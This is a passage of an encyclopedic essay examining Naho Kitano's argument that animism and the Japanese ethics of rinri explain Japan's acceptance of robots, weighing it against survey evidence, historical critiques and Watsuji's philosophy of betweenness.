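# Naho Kitano on rinri, animism and the place of robots in Japanese ethics

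## Kitano's papers and the start of robot ethics

Naho Kitano is a Japanese social scientist who wrote about robot ethics at Waseda University in Tokyo in the mid-2000s. She argued that Japanese people accept robots readily for two reasons. The first is animism, the belief that natural things such as mountains and trees have spirits, which in her account Japanese people also see in the tools they use. The second is that ethics in Japan, called rinri, concerns a person's place in relationships. She reads rinri as the reasonable way to keep order and harmony in human relationships.

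Kitano worked at Waseda's Graduate School of Social Sciences. She mentions in *‘Rinri’* (2006) that she also took part in a few government robot projects, including work on robots for rescue operations. The Dutch broadcaster VPRO introduced her as a social scientist and an entrepreneur in robotics in its *Interview met Naho Kitano*. Part of her evidence therefore comes from her own work experience, which gives it some authority and also some limits.

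### Three papers

Kitano's earliest paper on the subject is "Roboethics: a comparative analysis of social acceptance of robots between the West and Japan", published in the *Waseda Journal of Social Sciences* in 2005. By her later account, she showed in it that the Japanese government meant to promote robots as an advanced and competitive industry.

The second is the December 2006 article "'Rinri': An Incitement towards the Existence of Robots in Japanese Society". Kitano uses "incitement", an odd word here in English, to mean that rinri encourages Japanese people to build social robots (robots that work among people and interact with them) and to live with them. The article appeared in an issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics* on ethics and robotics, whose contents Capurro (2011) lists in *The Quest for Roboethics*. Most of the other contributors wrote about robots in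 general, discussing questions such as whether a robot can be a moral agent or who is responsible when a learning robot does damage. Only Kitano and Stefan Krebs, who wrote on robots in manga, took Japan as their subject.

"Animism, Rinri, Modernization; the Base of Japanese Robotics" is a separate paper from the 2006 article, though the two are easily confused. Later writers usually cite it as a contribution to the roboethics workshop at ICRA, the large annual robotics conference of the engineers' association IEEE, held in Rome in April 2007. The front matter of the proceedings, *2007 IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation* (2007), lists a full-day workshop called "Roboethics" on Saturday 14 April. The entry names the organisers but no speakers, so it does not confirm that Kitano gave a talk there.

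Wright (2021) summarised *Animism, Rinri, Modernization; the Base of Japanese Robotics* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute under the same title, and the summary shows how much Kitano's two papers share. Both describe the spirits of the sun, moon and mountains, the old custom of marking a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, and a robot company's visit to a shrine in 2005 to pray for its humanoid. Both also discuss Mr. Koda, a young Japanese traveller who apologised to his country after militants took him hostage in Iraq. Kitano's 2006 article dates his death to October 2005, but Wright gives the correct year, 2004.

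A deeper difference concerns what rinri covers. In the 2006 article, it concerns relationships between human beings, and Kitano needs a further argument to include robots. In Wright's summary, rinri already covers people's relationships with the natural phenomena around them, so including robots seems to require almost no further argument. Kitano's thinking may have changed, or the difference may come from Wright's paraphrase. Wright is a sympathetic reader who calls the Japanese relation to technology a beautiful sight and links it to Ubuntu, an African philosophy of interconnectedness that he admires. The 2006 article is the safer source for Kitano's exact claims.

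### Sanremo and the word "roboethics"

Kitano remarked in 2006 that she used "roboethics" in a general sense, while people at international conferences used it in very specific ways. Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, had coined the word for a symposium that he and Fiorella Operto organised in Sanremo in January 2004. Veruggio and Operto (2010) recount in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* that before then the word appeared neither in encyclopedias nor on Google. Kohji Ishihara, in an introduction to the field, points out that the Japanese roboticist S. Tachi had already referred to "robot ethics" in 2002.

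Veruggio uses "roboethics" to mean the human ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. He expressly excludes any "ethical chip" in the hardware and any ethical behaviour in the software. He also wants to rid robotics of what he calls its magical conception, and he blames films for the public's belief in robots with good or evil souls. To avoid confusion among engineers and philosophers, he proposed writing "intelligence" for humans and "intelligence*", with a star, for robots. Kitano's starting point is very different, since she explains the acceptance of robots by a belief in their spirits. She sees no harm in this belief, though she distinguishes the spirit of a tool from a mind of its own.

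There are two accounts of what the participants at Sanremo disagreed about, and they group the participants differently. The earlier one is by the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who later co-edited the journal issue with Kitano's article, and Veruggio (2005) reports it in *The Birth of Roboethics*. In her account, some participants regarded their work as strictly technical and felt no moral responsibility for it. Others asked short-term questions, such as whether a robot respects social conventions and helps old people. A third group asked about the long term, including whether rich countries should develop robots differently so that poor countries also benefit.

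Atsuo Takanishi, who builds humanoid robots at Waseda, groups the participants by where they came from. In *Humanoid Robots, and the Culture and History of the Japanese People*, Takanishi (2011) recalls that the Europeans called for caution. A United Nations expert on the digital divide warned that robots in homes would widen the gap between people with and without technology, and opposed transferring robot technology to weapons. The Americans answered that this transfer had already happened, since naval cruisers carried systems that, once someone switches them on, fire at incoming missiles without human involvement. They could not sign the declaration the Europeans wanted. The Japanese thought the whole discussion was premature. They said that robotics was in its earliest days and that engineers should first find useful applications, without which there would never be a proper market.

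Takanishi wrote this seven years after the event, and he belongs to one of the parties he describes. Cerqui's account is closer in time and does not mention nationality. Still, Takanishi's memory is consistent with another episode he reports. When his teacher Ichiro Kato began work on a walking humanoid at Waseda in 1970, another engineering professor told him to stop, because a two-legged metal robot would never walk. Takanishi takes this objection as typical of Japan, where in his view critics of humanoids have doubted the engineering, while critics in Europe and America worry about changes to society and about religious taboos.

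The Japanese did take part in early roboethics, despite the view that it was "premature". In February 2004, a month after Sanremo, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka signed a World Robot Declaration. Łichocki, Kahn and Billard (2011), in *Bringing Ethics into the Design and Use of Robots*, note that Veruggio counts it as one of the two events from which roboethics began. The signatories expected next-generation robots to coexist with people as partners, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. They also called for measures to promote public acceptance of robots. The declaration is rather thin as ethics, since it contains promises about robots and hardly any duties for their makers, but it fits the position that Takanishi ascribes to his Japanese colleagues.

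The field then quickly gained institutions. IEEE's robotics society set up a technical committee on roboethics in 2004, with the Japanese engineer Kazuo Tanie among its founding chairs, and the committee ran a workshop in Barcelona in April 2005. A European research network paid for a longer meeting in Genoa in February and March 2006, which produced a "roadmap" of ethical problems in robotics with contributions from more than fifty people. Takanishi became a co-chair of the committee and helped to organise its workshops in Rome in 2007 and again in 2009. The 2009 workshop was to meet in Kobe, according to *Roboethics Workshop at IEEE Conference in Japan* (2008), a notice on the blog Moral Machines. Kitano was therefore writing for a young field with European founders, in which the most visible Japanese members were engineers.

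### The robot policy behind the argument

Kitano's 2006 article begins with economics and discusses spirits later. Japan had become known as the "Robot Kingdom" after the war by putting industrial robots into its factories on a scale no other country matched. By the time Kitano wrote, the government wanted robots to be used outside factories. Its slogan was "Robot-Technology", or RT, which meant combining know-how from research, industry, the economy and education around the robot, not studying robots as machines. Planners hoped this would create a new industry.

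Kitano describes a plan in roughly three stages, under which robots would be technically and socially ready to work in homes and public places by 2025. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) estimated that in the last stage, from 2015 to 2025, the robot market could be worth up to 6.2 trillion yen, or about 62 billion dollars at 100 yen to the dollar. Kitano does not break this figure down into factory robots, household robots and other types, so the forecast is hard to check.

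Veruggio and Operto put METI's investment in humanoids at 40 billion yen. In February 2007, two months after Kitano's article, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe introduced Innovation 25, a plan for Japanese society, and above all the household, in 2025. The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010) describes the way of life the plan promoted as robot-dependent, and presents robots as the government's answer to demographic decline. The Machine Industry Memorial Foundation, a think tank, calculated that robots could fill the jobs of 3.5 million people by 2025 and save 2.1 trillion yen in insurance payments for the elderly that year.

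Takao Kobayashi, who worked on the think tank's study, named the obstacles in a Reuters report that Capurro quotes: robots cost too much, they could not yet do enough, "and then there are the mindsets of people". He added that people needed to have the will to use robots. This is awkward for Kitano, because a forecaster would be unlikely to have listed that will as missing if Japanese culture had already given it to people.

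What happened to household robots partly supports him. Visitors from all over the world had admired the humanoids at the 2005 Aichi Expo. Eight years later, Kojiro Honda (2013) observed in *工学倫理とロボット倫理* ("Engineering Ethics and Robot Ethics") that Japanese household robots had still not filled the shops, although basic research was progressing in the universities. He tells of a Panasonic engineer who had to explain why the company was late with a robot vacuum cleaner. The engineer insisted that the company had the technology but could not guarantee complete safety, because a cleaning robot might, for example, bump into the family's Buddhist altar, with its candle. Honda's complaint concerns homes and not the industry as a whole, so it does not refute the figure of 6.2 trillion yen, but it does count against the expectation that a friendly public would be enough to bring robots into homes.

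Kitano knew that the public's goodwill was not enough. She wrote that domestic robots would require ordinances and safety guidelines, and that the people who drew these up should take ethical advice. Yet she found little discussion of roboethics in Japan, and what there was tended to be practical. In the government projects she knew from the inside, she hardly ever had a chance to raise ethical questions while engineers were developing a robot. This is one person's experience of a few projects, and she offers no survey to support it. However, in *日本におけるロボット倫理学* ("Robot Ethics in Japan"), Shinpei Okamoto (2013) still judged the country's presence in the field to be very slight, and cited Kitano's 2005 article in support.

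Kitano's view that the silence is not a failing is more open to dispute than her observation of it. Japanese people expect robots to be safe, harmonious and useful, sometimes even cute, and she thinks this confidence raises interest in robots and spurs engineers to improve them. Honda takes nearly the opposite view in *From Engineering Ethics to Robot Ethics* (2022), writing that Japan has fallen behind other developed countries in robot development since the Expo, partly because it was slow to examine ethical issues. The case of the vacuum cleaner makes his view plausible, since a company with no agreed standard of acceptable risk may well decide not to sell its product.

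Kitano attributes Japan's acceptance of robots to its customs and beliefs, and treats the government's programme as the setting. Šabanović (2014), who names Kitano among the scholars offering cultural explanations, points to critical studies in which cause and effect are partly reversed. According to these studies, government, industry and universities worked for years to present robots as native to Japanese culture in order to win the public over. Kitano's description of the RT strategy, which aimed to make robots socially ready by 2025, is compatible with either explanation.

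### "The West" as a mirror

Before beginning her argument, Kitano cautions that neither Japan nor the West is a uniform entity with a single tradition. She does not firmly define "the West" and uses the term only as "a mirror" in which to see Japan. She needs a mirror because the customs she wants to describe are intangible to Japanese people, who take them for granted.

This method is reasonable enough, and it lowers the burden of proof, because a contrast can reveal a Japanese habit even if its account of the West is crude. But the caution covers only what Kitano says about Japan with the help of the contrast. In the body of the article she also states, without qualification, that ethics in the West has a more subjective and individualistic basis, and that people in the West debate what robots and humans are in a way that the Japanese are unlikely to. These are claims about the West itself,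 and they need evidence that the contrast cannot provide.

Kitano's evidence is narrow. For the Western image of robots, she names two fiction writers, Karel Čapek and Isaac Asimov. Her example from the philosophical debate is José María Galván, a Catholic priest and philosopher who holds that humanoids can never replace an action that originates in free will. Galván had already had contact with Japanese roboticists. According to Veruggio, he spoke on the ethics of technology at a 2001 conference on humanoid robots hosted by Waseda University.

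## Animism: do tools and robots have spirits?

Kitano begins her argument about animism with two old words, *mi* for a god and *tama* for a spirit. She traces the belief in spirits in nature to prehistory and connects it with the myths of Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion. Each god has its own name and character, and the gods control natural events and human affairs. She says the belief later spread to artificial things, until people thought that every utensil in daily use had a spirit, and that the spirits of tools are in harmony with human beings. Her argument depends heavily on this harmony, because a hostile or indifferent spirit would give nobody a reason to welcome a robot.

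### How a tool acquires a spirit

Kitano relies on Mitsukuni Yoshida, a historian of science, to extend the argument from mountains to tools. The car maker Mazda published his book *The Culture of Anima* in 1985 ("anima" is Latin for soul). In Yoshida's account, everything in nature has anima, so a thing made of natural material has it too, but this anima comes alive only when the thing starts to work alongside a person as a tool. Tools are companions in life and work, so people often name them. The importance of use as well as material helps Kitano's argument, since robots are made of metal and plastic.

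Kitano's own evidence consists of customs, beginning with the pre-modern Japanese practice of marking tools with the owner's name and the date of first use. She takes that date as the moment when the tool gained its spiritual existence and became identified with its owner. The custom fits Yoshida's theory less well than she suggests, because in that theory a tool has its own name, as a companion would. The marks could simply record who owned a tool and how old it was, and Kitano cites no user who explained them in spiritual terms.

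Kitano concedes that the custom has become less common, especially with industrial robots, but she thinks the belief survives in how people treat objects, including mechanical ones. When a tool breaks after long service, they take it to a temple or shrine for a ritual burning instead of throwing it out. At New Year, some people take their cars to a shrine to pray for a year without accidents. In December 2005, the company Tmsuk took Kiyomori, a humanoid robot it had developed with Takanishi's laboratory, to the Munakata Taisha shrine and prayed for the robot's safety and the success of the robot industry.

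Kitano's best example is the burning of tools, which is hard to explain if people regard a broken tool as mere rubbish. The Kiyomori visit is weaker evidence, partly because it was a product launch as well as a religious act. A blogger at We Make Money Not Art, which covers art and technology, described it at the time as the robot's debut and found its manner idiosyncratic and nationalistic. Kiyomori was named after a twelfth-century samurai politician and wore armour from the firm that had supplied Akira Kurosawa's film *Ran*. The ceremony included the traditional prayer of two bows, two claps and one bow. But a manufacturer can pray for a safe product without believing that the product has a spirit, and so can a driver at New Year.

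Kitano distinguishes belief in a robot's spirit from the idea that the robot has its own subjectivity, the inner life that robots have in Western science fiction. In her account, a tool's spirit depends on its relationship with its owner. A robot that stays close to its owner and serves for many years is likely to seem to have a spirit, and it keeps this identity only while the owner is using it. Kitano is describing a way of relating to the world that people practise without talking about it, and she does not claim that Japanese people think robots are conscious.

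This limit protects Kitano from the easy objection that no sensible person thinks a vacuum cleaner has feelings. But it also means that a tool gains its spirit only after someone has bought it, whether on the first day of use or after years of service. Her animism can therefore explain why an owner grows attached to an old robot, but it is less clear how it would make people willing to let a new one into the house. Yet she also writes that society may easily accept autonomous robots because of the belief in their spirit.

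### Belief in spirits and affinity

The Japanese philosopher Kureha (2021) gives the most detailed criticism of this argument in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"). He criticizes what he calls the theory of techno-animism, which holds that their religious traditions lead the Japanese to see a spirit in machines and seek a friendly relation with them. Kureha names Kitano as one of its supporters, though the idea is older than her work. In 1973 the anthropologist Tadao Umesao told a design congress in Kyoto that the gods were moving from the fields into buildings, machines and tools, and he cited the rice cakes people offered to their telephones and televisions at New Year. Another anthropologist, Takuji Okuno, used the word "techno-animism" in a 1983 essay. Kureha first doubts that this attitude exists, and he also objects that praising it does harm.

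He finds the theory vague about who "the Japanese" are. Its supporters do not say whether the term includes foreign residents, or the people of Hokkaido and Okinawa, whose cultures developed separately. They also compare different regions and stress different religions. Kitano stresses Shinto and contrasts Japan with the West, while Okuno stresses Buddhism and contrasts East Asia with Western Europe.

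"Spirit" can mean life, mind or divinity. Umesao stresses divinity, while Okuno stresses life and mind. Kitano is clearer than either about what spirit is not, since she denies that a tool's spirit is a mind of its own. But she moves from named gods who rule nature to the spirits of utensils without explaining what the two have in common, and a person could easily believe in a mountain god without believing that a rice cooker has a spirit.

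Kureha's most useful point is that believing a thing has a spirit is different from feeling affinity for it. Someone who hits a television because the picture is bad is treating it as a living thing while being violent to it. In a 2016 study by Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues, children who had abused a robot saw it as humanlike and not as a mere machine. They had abused it out of curiosity, for fun, or because others had told them to.

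Japanese folklore has its own counterexample in the *tsukumogami*, tools that acquire a soul after long use and turn into gods or monsters. They appear in a tale from the Muromachi period (roughly the fourteenth to sixteenth centuries), and their forerunners appear in a collection from several centuries earlier. Some of these tools curse people rather than befriend them. Kureha uses the stories to argue that belief in spirits in artefacts is much older than supporters of techno-animism think. This is a little unfair to Kitano, who cites pre-modern tools herself. But the curses do count against her, because they show that the tradition she invokes included tools with spirits that were not in harmony with people. She could reply that whether a tool behaves well depends on whether its owner treats it properly, a condition she adds when she turns to rinri.

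### Surveys of attitudes to robots

If belief and affinity are separate, each needs its own evidence. For affinity, Kureha relies mainly on surveys published between 2007 and 2015. They concern the robots of their time and provide little evidence of what Japanese people think of robots now, but they cover the years when Kitano was writing.

The best-known survey is by Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people’s culture and prior experiences with Aibo*. They asked 467 people from seven countries to rate fourteen statements from 1 to 5 in a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. About half the participants came from universities and half from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. On interaction with robots, where a higher score is more negative, Americans averaged 1.49, the British 1.67, the Japanese 1.75, Germans 2.10 and Mexicans 3.64, though only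 21 Mexicans took part. On emotions in dealing with robots, the Japanese average was the most negative. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the popular belief that the Japanese love robots was wrong.

The figures count less against Kitano's view than that conclusion does. Americans and Japanese did not differ to a statistically significant degree on any of the three scales. The Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society, and more negative only about emotions. The comparison with the Germans is unreliable, however, because Aibo enthusiasts, who liked robots better than other people did, made up 60 per cent of the Japanese sample and 38 per cent of the German one. The study does not support the idea that the Japanese are fonder of robots than Americans are, and it cannot settle how they compare with Europeans.

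Two studies of students that Kureha cites suggest something similar. In 2008 Nomura's group used a questionnaire to compare how students in Japan, South Korea and the United States imagined robots. The Koreans and Americans had both positive and negative images of robots, while the Japanese didn't hold either very strongly. In 2014 Kerstin Haring and colleagues found that Japanese and European students were similarly positive about robots.

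People answering questionnaires on this subject may give the answer they think their culture expects. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, therefore added an implicit association test to their comparison of staff at Indiana University and Osaka University. In this test, a participant uses two keys to sort pictures and words as fast as possible. If the participant sorts faster when "robot" and "pleasant" share a key than when "human" and "pleasant" do, they associate robots more strongly than humans with pleasant things.

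In the questionnaire, the Japanese staff were slightly friendlier to robots. On a scale from -3 (strongly prefers people) to +3 (strongly prefers robots), Japanese men averaged -1.76 and American men -2.23. In the test with pleasant words, both groups associated pleasantness more with humans than with robots, by similar margins. In a second test, which used silhouettes of weapons, both groups associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and the Americans did so more strongly. Kureha suggests that the gap between the questionnaire and the word test may reflect social pressure in Japan to appear positive about robots. That is possible, but MacDorman and colleagues caution that such tests also pick up associations from the surrounding culture and do not reveal what a person "really" believes. Men also made up 95 per cent of the Japanese sample but only about half of the American one.

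According to the same paper, Japanese researchers in earlier interviews often gave Shinto animism as a reason for Japan's acceptance of robots, but none of them admitted to believing in it personally. This may be a bigger problem for Kitano than the scores. Kitano can answer that people practise this belief without voicing it, but that makes the belief very hard to test, because everyone could deny it and still hold it.

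Humanoid robots are a partial exception to the pattern of small differences. Haring's Japanese students liked them better than the Europeans did. *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK* (Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, 2015), an online survey, found that British people felt more negative about them than Japanese people did. But Kureha also cites a 2017 study by Hiroko Kamide and Tatsuo Arai in which Americans felt more comfortable with humanlike robots than the Japanese did. He adds that a liking for humanoids alone would not confirm techno-animism, which predicts friendliness to artefacts whether or not they look human. Christian unease about machines in human form might explain the European dislike, but personal faith does not seem to, since Nomura and colleagues found no correlation between acceptance and religious commitment.

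### Surveys of belief in spirits

The evidence for belief is better, and Kureha grants this part of the theory some support. He sets aside a kind of animism common to all people. Experiments showed that people see moving geometric shapes as alive and treat computers as social partners, but they do this automatically and don't act as if the shapes were really alive. The relevant evidence for Kitano's thesis is what people say when asked directly. In a survey Yamagata published in 1999, students in Japan were more likely than those in Britain and Ireland to say that living and non-living things alike have life or a soul. Takahashi reported in 2020 that Japanese students were also more likely than American students to say that a soul can dwell in a thing.

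Both surveys were of students, and surveys of adults in general give a different impression. Pew Research Center (2024) found that half of Japanese adults say that mountains, rivers or trees have spirits. This does not strongly support Kitano, because the figure for the United States is similar. The Wild Hunt's *Global Survey Finds Rise in Pagan-Aligned Beliefs Across Religiously Diverse Nations* (2025) cites a later Pew survey in which 48 per cent there say that such things can have spirits. The two questions were worded differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

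The survey results on objects are worse for Kitano's account. Pew Research Center (2025) reports in *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* that people in Europe and East Asia were generally the least likely to say that certain objects can have spirits or spiritual energies. In Japan, 22 per cent of Buddhists said so, as did 22 per cent of people with no religion. The question's examples were crystals, jewels and stones rather than the much-used tools Kitano has in mind, and someone might deny a spirit to a crystal but grant one to a grandmother's sewing needles. Still, if belief in the spirits of things were as general in Japan as she suggests, one would expect a higher figure.

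More recent surveys about robots and AI in Japan have asked about minds and social roles, not spirits. A 2025 online survey by Sakamoto, Uchida and colleagues at Osaka University started from the problem that users often find it hard to attribute opinions to conversational robots. This agrees with Kitano's view that a robot's spirit is not a mind. Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026) reports an August 2026 poll in which 24.9 per cent of respondents in Japan expected more advanced AI to replace their friends and families, and 65.1 per cent did not. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* uses 2025 survey data to describe the Japanese as pessimistic about AI in general, in much the same way as people in several Western countries.

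### Does animism lead people to care about robots?

Unlike the surveys above, *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) measured belief in spirits and attitudes to robots in the same people, 1,802 in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. The attitude it measured was "moral care for robots", the view that it is wrong to harm them. After seeing pictures of three humanoids, participants rated thirteen situations from completely acceptable to completely unacceptable. In one, a person keeps firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. In another, someone makes fun of a robot for drawing badly.

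The Japanese showed more moral care by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.54), a medium-sized difference. The researchers then examined what was associated with moral care, holding constant age, gender, education, empathy and experience with robots. In Japan, one standard deviation more animism went with about 0.19 standard deviations more care. In the United States, care fell with anthropocentrism, the view that human beings are the most important beings and other things exist to serve them (coefficient -0.22, compared with only -0.06 in Japan). Religious belief went with slightly more care in Japan and slightly less in the United States, but this association disappeared once the model included animism and anthropocentrism.

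This is the best quantitative support for Kitano's thesis. One item in the animism scale, about whether old clothes and tools hold part of the soul of their previous owners, is close to her own description. But Japanese and American participants did not differ significantly in animism, so the higher Japanese care for robots cannot come simply from greater animism, at least as this scale measures it. Ikari and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries mainly to anthropocentrism, which was stronger in the United States. If they are right, explaining the difference means explaining the American attitude at least as much as the Japanese one.

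The correlation within Japan also does not show that animism causes care. Participants answered all the questions in a single survey, so the influence could run the other way. People who are already fond of a robot or a car may be more willing to agree that things have souls. A third factor could also produce both answers. The researchers controlled for empathy but did not measure how cute participants found the robots, which they say might matter more in Japan. Their model explained only 17 per cent of the variation in care among the Japanese, compared with 29 per cent among the Americans.

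The American results also give reason to doubt that animism alone explains the Japanese attitude to robots. In the United States, animism was associated with slightly less care for robots (-0.07). Ikari and colleagues suggest that where people draw a sharp line between humans and machines, a robot that seems close to human may repel them. If so, animism would lead to affinity only in a culture that already accepted such beings.

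The measurement is also a problem, because the researchers combined items about souls in objects with items about whether a television has emotions or a computer has a mind of its own. The answers were consistent enough to justify this statistically, but it merges the spirit of a tool with the subjectivity of a machine, which Kitano keeps apart. Thinking it wrong to shoot at a robot is also different from wanting one in the house, which is the kind of acceptance she set out to explain.

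### Harmony with nature

Kitano presents the harmony between people and their tools as an extension of an old belief about nature. Kureha's remaining objection is that the Japanese tradition of living in harmony with nature is largely a modern self-image. He compares techno-animism with what the philosopher Masahiro Morioka called "eco-nationalism", the idea that spreading one's own nation's traditions and values will solve environmental problems.

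Historians provide good evidence for his argument. Katsutaka Hōjō argues that the traditional Japanese countryside was less green than people now imagine. People had cleared land since prehistory, and treeless land was widespread until modern times, above all from the late sixteenth century through the Edo period. People forgot this after the Second World War because large cedar plantations were established and villages emptied. Conrad Totman, in his history of Japanese forestry, describes two great crises of over-cutting before industrialisation. The forests survived the second because the shogunate and the villages restricted felling and planted trees, for practical reasons rather than out of love of nature.

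Present-day surveys do not show that the Japanese are especially close to nature either. In slides for a 2022 symposium, Kureha reports that more than 70 per cent of respondents to Yamagata's survey, whatever their nationality or religion, agreed that humans, animals and plants are all fellows. In a 2015 comparison of four countries, Koreans tended to see nature as a partner, while the Japanese, like the Americans, tended to see it as scenery.

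Not all of this counts against Kitano's argument. People can believe that a mountain has a god and still cut down its trees, and she does not claim that the Japanese were careful foresters. But the objection does weaken her picture of harmony. Ikuo Nakamura, a scholar of religion, studied the memorial services that Japanese whaling communities held for the whales they killed, which others cite as proof of kindness to animals. He concluded that the services arose from awe and fear. People could have the same motives for taking broken tools to a shrine to be burned. The owner may well believe that the tool has a spirit, and may fear what it would do if it were thrown away.

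## Rinri: can a robot have a place in ethical relationships?

Even if every well-used tool had a spirit, people could not necessarily expect ethical conduct from it. Kitano links spirits to ethical conduct through rinri and an account of human beings that she borrows from the philosopher Tetsurō Watsuji (1889–1960).

### The word and its translations

Kitano defines rinri through its two Chinese characters. *Rin* means a mass of people that keeps order, and *ri* means a reasonable way of doing something. The word spread in the Edo period (1603–1868) as a Confucian term. Confucian teaching named five basic relationships, including those between ruler and subject and between father and son, and gave each side duties suited to its position. The Tokugawa shogunate used Confucianism, together with the warrior code *bushidō*, to secure its rule. Samurai owed their lords absolute loyalty, and society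 applauded those who died to show it.

In the nineteenth century, Japanese scholars needed a word for the Western idea of "ethics". Kitano traces their attempts using a 2003 dictionary of philosophical translations. In 1870 the philosopher and politician Amane Nishi chose *meikyō-gaku*, which Kitano explains as the study of a person's essence to learn that person's place in relationships. In 1879 the translation was *dōtoku-gaku*, the study of morality. Rinri followed in 1881 and has been the usual word since.

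Kitano sees this history as a struggle to understand a foreign idea. But she also lists rinri among the old words that changed their meaning when they took on a Western concept, so we can't tell from its Edo meaning what Japanese people mean by it now. Similarly, the English word "ethics" comes from Greek words for custom and character, but this doesn't show that English speakers think ethics is a matter of custom.

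Kitano's main example from present-day Japan is Koda, a 24-year-old backpacker whom militants took hostage and killed in Iraq in October 2004. He had entered the country although the Japanese government had advised people to leave. He pleaded for his life in Japanese, but people at home condemned him and his family while he was still in danger. After his death, his parents apologised publicly for "making trouble for all of you" and showed no anger at the killers or the government. Kitano concludes that the Japanese still expect everyone to act according to their social position, and shame those who do not.

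What one family said in such a week is weak evidence about a nation's ethics. The parents may have apologised because the public was attacking them, whatever they thought of their son's journey. If so, the example shows how an ethics of social position can silence people, since the family had good reason to complain but no accepted way to do it. Kitano calls the case a tragedy but does not criticise the condemnation, and her account of rinri gives people no way to object that their social position is itself unjust.

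### Watsuji's betweenness

Watsuji built his ethics on *ningen*, the ordinary Japanese word for a human being, which combines the characters for "person" and "between". The sourcebook chapter *Watsuji Tetsurō* (2015) explains that the characters point to the relationship between one person and others who share a cultural space. Watsuji called this relationship *aidagara*, or betweenness. He developed the idea partly in opposition to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He thought Heidegger's account of human existence was too individualistic and emphasized time at the expense of space, culture and climate.

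Watsuji uses ningen to mean both the individual and the society that exists between individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watsuji Tetsurō* describes betweenness as the space in which people face each other and can either keep a safe distance or form close relationships, which depend on trust.

Kitano reports the double meaning but simplifies how its two sides fit together. She describes a system in which group members respect each other and each has a determined social status. In Watsuji's theory, the two sides negate each other. A person becomes an individual by breaking away from the community, and the community exists because individuals in turn give up their separateness. Watsuji therefore treats breaking away as a necessary part of ethical life, while in Kitano's account it leads only to condemnation and shame.

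Watsuji's work is also weak evidence of what Japanese people generally think. Graham Mayeda quotes the scholar David Dilworth on Watsuji's view that rinri had lost its original meaning in the modern world and declined into an ethics of isolated individuals. Watsuji thought modern people had to recover betweenness, so Kitano cannot simply assume that her contemporaries live by it.

### From the owner to the robot

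Kitano's argument about robots takes up only a few paragraphs. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Ethics concerns people's places in relationships and the harmony between them.
2. A human being exists as a person through such relationships.
3. An object in use takes its identity from its owner.
4. A robot in use therefore has a place in human relationships.
5. If the owner treats the robot properly, it should respect the owner, act in harmony and behave ethically.

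Like any tool, the robot has this identity only while someone is using it, and Kitano adds that only the human can create the relationship.

The first two premises are plausible if they mean that relationships shape people and their duties. The third is plausible for some possessions, such as a carpenter's favourite plane. The fourth step is the first weak one, because a thing can have a place in a relationship without being a party to it. A wedding ring, for example, gets its identity from a marriage but is not one of the spouses. The title of Kimura's *Machine Connecting a Human to a Human*, which discusses the roboticist Masahiro Mori's Buddhist philosophy, suggests this more modest place for a robot, as a link between people.

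Kitano's own restriction makes the step harder. Watsuji's betweenness holds between people who can each trust, disappoint or leave the other. In Kitano's version, the owner alone creates the relationship and ends it by putting the robot away. Although she uses Watsuji's term, her version lacks the mutual dependence that made betweenness a basis for ethics.

The word "should" in the fifth step is ambiguous. If Kitano means that a well-treated robot will behave well, she is wrong, since a robot with a faulty brake will run into people however kindly its owner speaks to it. If she means that owners expect good behaviour, she may be right, but their expectation does not make the robot behave well. It may still lead engineers to build better robots, as she hopes, but then the engineers are making the ethical effort, not the robot.

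Three invented cases, none of them Kitano's, test the argument further.

A nursing home might own one care robot that thirty residents share. If the robot's identity comes from its legal owner, its ethical relationship is with a company, and the residents have no part in it. If its identity comes from whoever is using it, it has thirty identities, and the argument doesn't establish whom it should help first when two residents call. The home needs a rule of fairness, which has to come from outside the relationship between owner and robot.

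An owner might name a robot, clean it every evening, and one day tell it to injure a neighbour. According to Kitano's fifth step, the robot should respect its owner and act in harmony, but harmony with this owner would mean injuring someone else. Kitano could reasonably reply that giving such an order is not proper treatment of a robot. That reply relies on a standard of right and wrong that applies whatever the owner wants, and samurai loyalty, her own example of rinri, doesn't provide one.

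On Kitano's account, a robot that is sold loses its identity when its first owner stops using it and gains another from the buyer, although the machine and its stored data are the same. People do not lose their identity in this way. A widow is still the same person after her husband's death. The account also fits badly with Kitano's best evidence for animism, the practice of taking broken tools to a shrine. If a tool had its spiritual identity only while in use, its owner would have no reason to do this.

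These cases bear on whether Kitano's robot is a moral being. Inonohara (2022), in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* ("Recent Debates on the Moral Status of Robots"), separates two questions in the philosophical debate. The older question is whether people can hold a robot itself responsible for what it does (moral agency). The later one is whether people owe a robot consideration for its own sake (moral standing).

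Kitano's argument does not establish that a robot has moral agency or moral standing. Her robot has no agency, because its good conduct depends on its owner and its makers, and she denies that its spirit is a mind of its own. It comes closer to having standing, since the owner must treat it properly, but this duty serves the harmony between them and ends when the owner stops using the robot. "Moral being" is therefore too strong a term for the robot, which has only a role that depends on its owner. An embassy's car has a similar status, since the police may not search it only because it belongs to the embassy, and it loses this protection when the embassy sells it.

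A defender of Kitano could refuse to separate these questions. Nemura (2023), in *ロボット倫理はどこに向かうのか* ("Where Is Robot Ethics Heading?"), argues that nothing becomes a moral agent or an object of moral concern by having a certain substance. Instead, people construct both concepts in concrete situations, through the interaction of everything present, living or not. A robot could then acquire moral standing through the way people live with it. This is probably the best philosophical basis for Kitano's idea, but to adopt it she would have to give up the rule that the owner alone makes the relationship.

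### Betweenness without an owner

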